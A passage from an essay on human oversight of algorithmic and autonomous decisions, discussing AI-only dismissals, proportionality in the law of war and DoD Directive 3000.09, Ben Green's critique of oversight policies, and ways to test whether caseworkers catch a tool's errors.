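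California's 2026 ban on dismissals decided by AI alone covers only one type of decision, but "alone" is hard to interpret for much the same reason as "solely" in the GDPR. A manager who approves 200 dismissals from a list in an afternoon has taken part in each one, but she may not have considered any of them. Whether she did has to be judged from evidence such as how long she spent on each file and whether she ever removed a name.

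### Judgment over the use of force

The law of war places duties on the people who decide on an attack rather than on the design of the systems they use. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and must cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive.

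Robert Alexy's formula also compares harm with gain, but the Protocol has no scale for either. Software could estimate how many civilians are in a building, but an officer would still have to compare their lives with the value of destroying what is inside. Suppose an army lets its software approve any strike expected to kill fewer than five civilians. That limit can't be the whole test, because four deaths may be excessive if the target is a parked lorry. It would also move part of the judgment to whoever set the limit, perhaps months before the attack.

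The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts proportionality as a binding rule of war. Its policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a person to approve every target. A ship's defences against incoming missiles may have to fire before anyone could review each shot, but a commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding when and where to switch them on. The word "appropriate" allows for such differences, but it also makes violations hard to identify. Among other procedures, the directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. It is a department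 policy, so the Pentagon can change it without Congress's approval.

Criminal law covers only part of what the rule on proportionality forbids. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, an attacker is guilty only if they know that the harm will be *clearly* excessive. A commander who trusted a badly wrong estimate of the number of civilians may have judged poorly without committing a crime under the statute.

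### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for a person to oversee government software. He objects that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies nevertheless make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. An agency can answer doubts about a tool by pointing out that an official always has the final say, and that official can then take the blame if the tool causes harm.

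Experiments on people who decide with machine advice largely support Green's objection about ability, at least for tasks in which the person has no information that the machine lacks. The call screeners in Allegheny County are a partial exception because they could check the original records and act on them. The objection is therefore strongest against rules that require a person's involvement without providing the conditions that person needs.

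It is harder to test whether such rules legitimize bad tools, because nobody has a record of the tools that agencies would have rejected if they could not promise human oversight. The argument is plausible because a promise of review is easy to make and officials have an interest in making it. But some oversight rules also constrain how tools are used. Without Article 22, the customer in Austria might never have learned that she could demand an explanation for a refusal over €10 a month.

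Green proposes moving the main check from the individual official to the institution. Before using a tool, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all. If the agency relies on human oversight, it would need evidence that people can provide that oversight. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could refuse to approve the tool. This puts the burden of proof on the agency that chose the tool instead of on the caseworker who uses it.

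His proposal has drawbacks. A slow review can expose families to unaided officials' mistakes for longer, and those mistakes may be worse than the software's. Public review could also give bad tools new legitimacy if the reviewers lack the time or expertise to question the agency's evidence. An agency could reduce both problems by starting with a small trial and publishing its results.

In a September 2025 paper on human oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns against assuming that a person in the process makes a system safe. It says overseers need enough information to recognize a problem, the authority and practical means to change the outcome, and working conditions that let them use these. These criteria are compatible with Article 14, but an override button isn't enough to meet them, because an office can provide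 one and still assign overseers too many files.

Before an agency puts a tool into use, it can partly test whether caseworkers would catch the tool's errors. It could give them realistic practice files in which some of the scores are wrong, set the usual deadlines, and count how many errors they correct and how many accurate scores they wrongly change. If they missed most of the errors, the agency could no longer cite the caseworker's final say as a reason to trust the tool, so it would have to improve the tool or the working conditions, or do without the tool.
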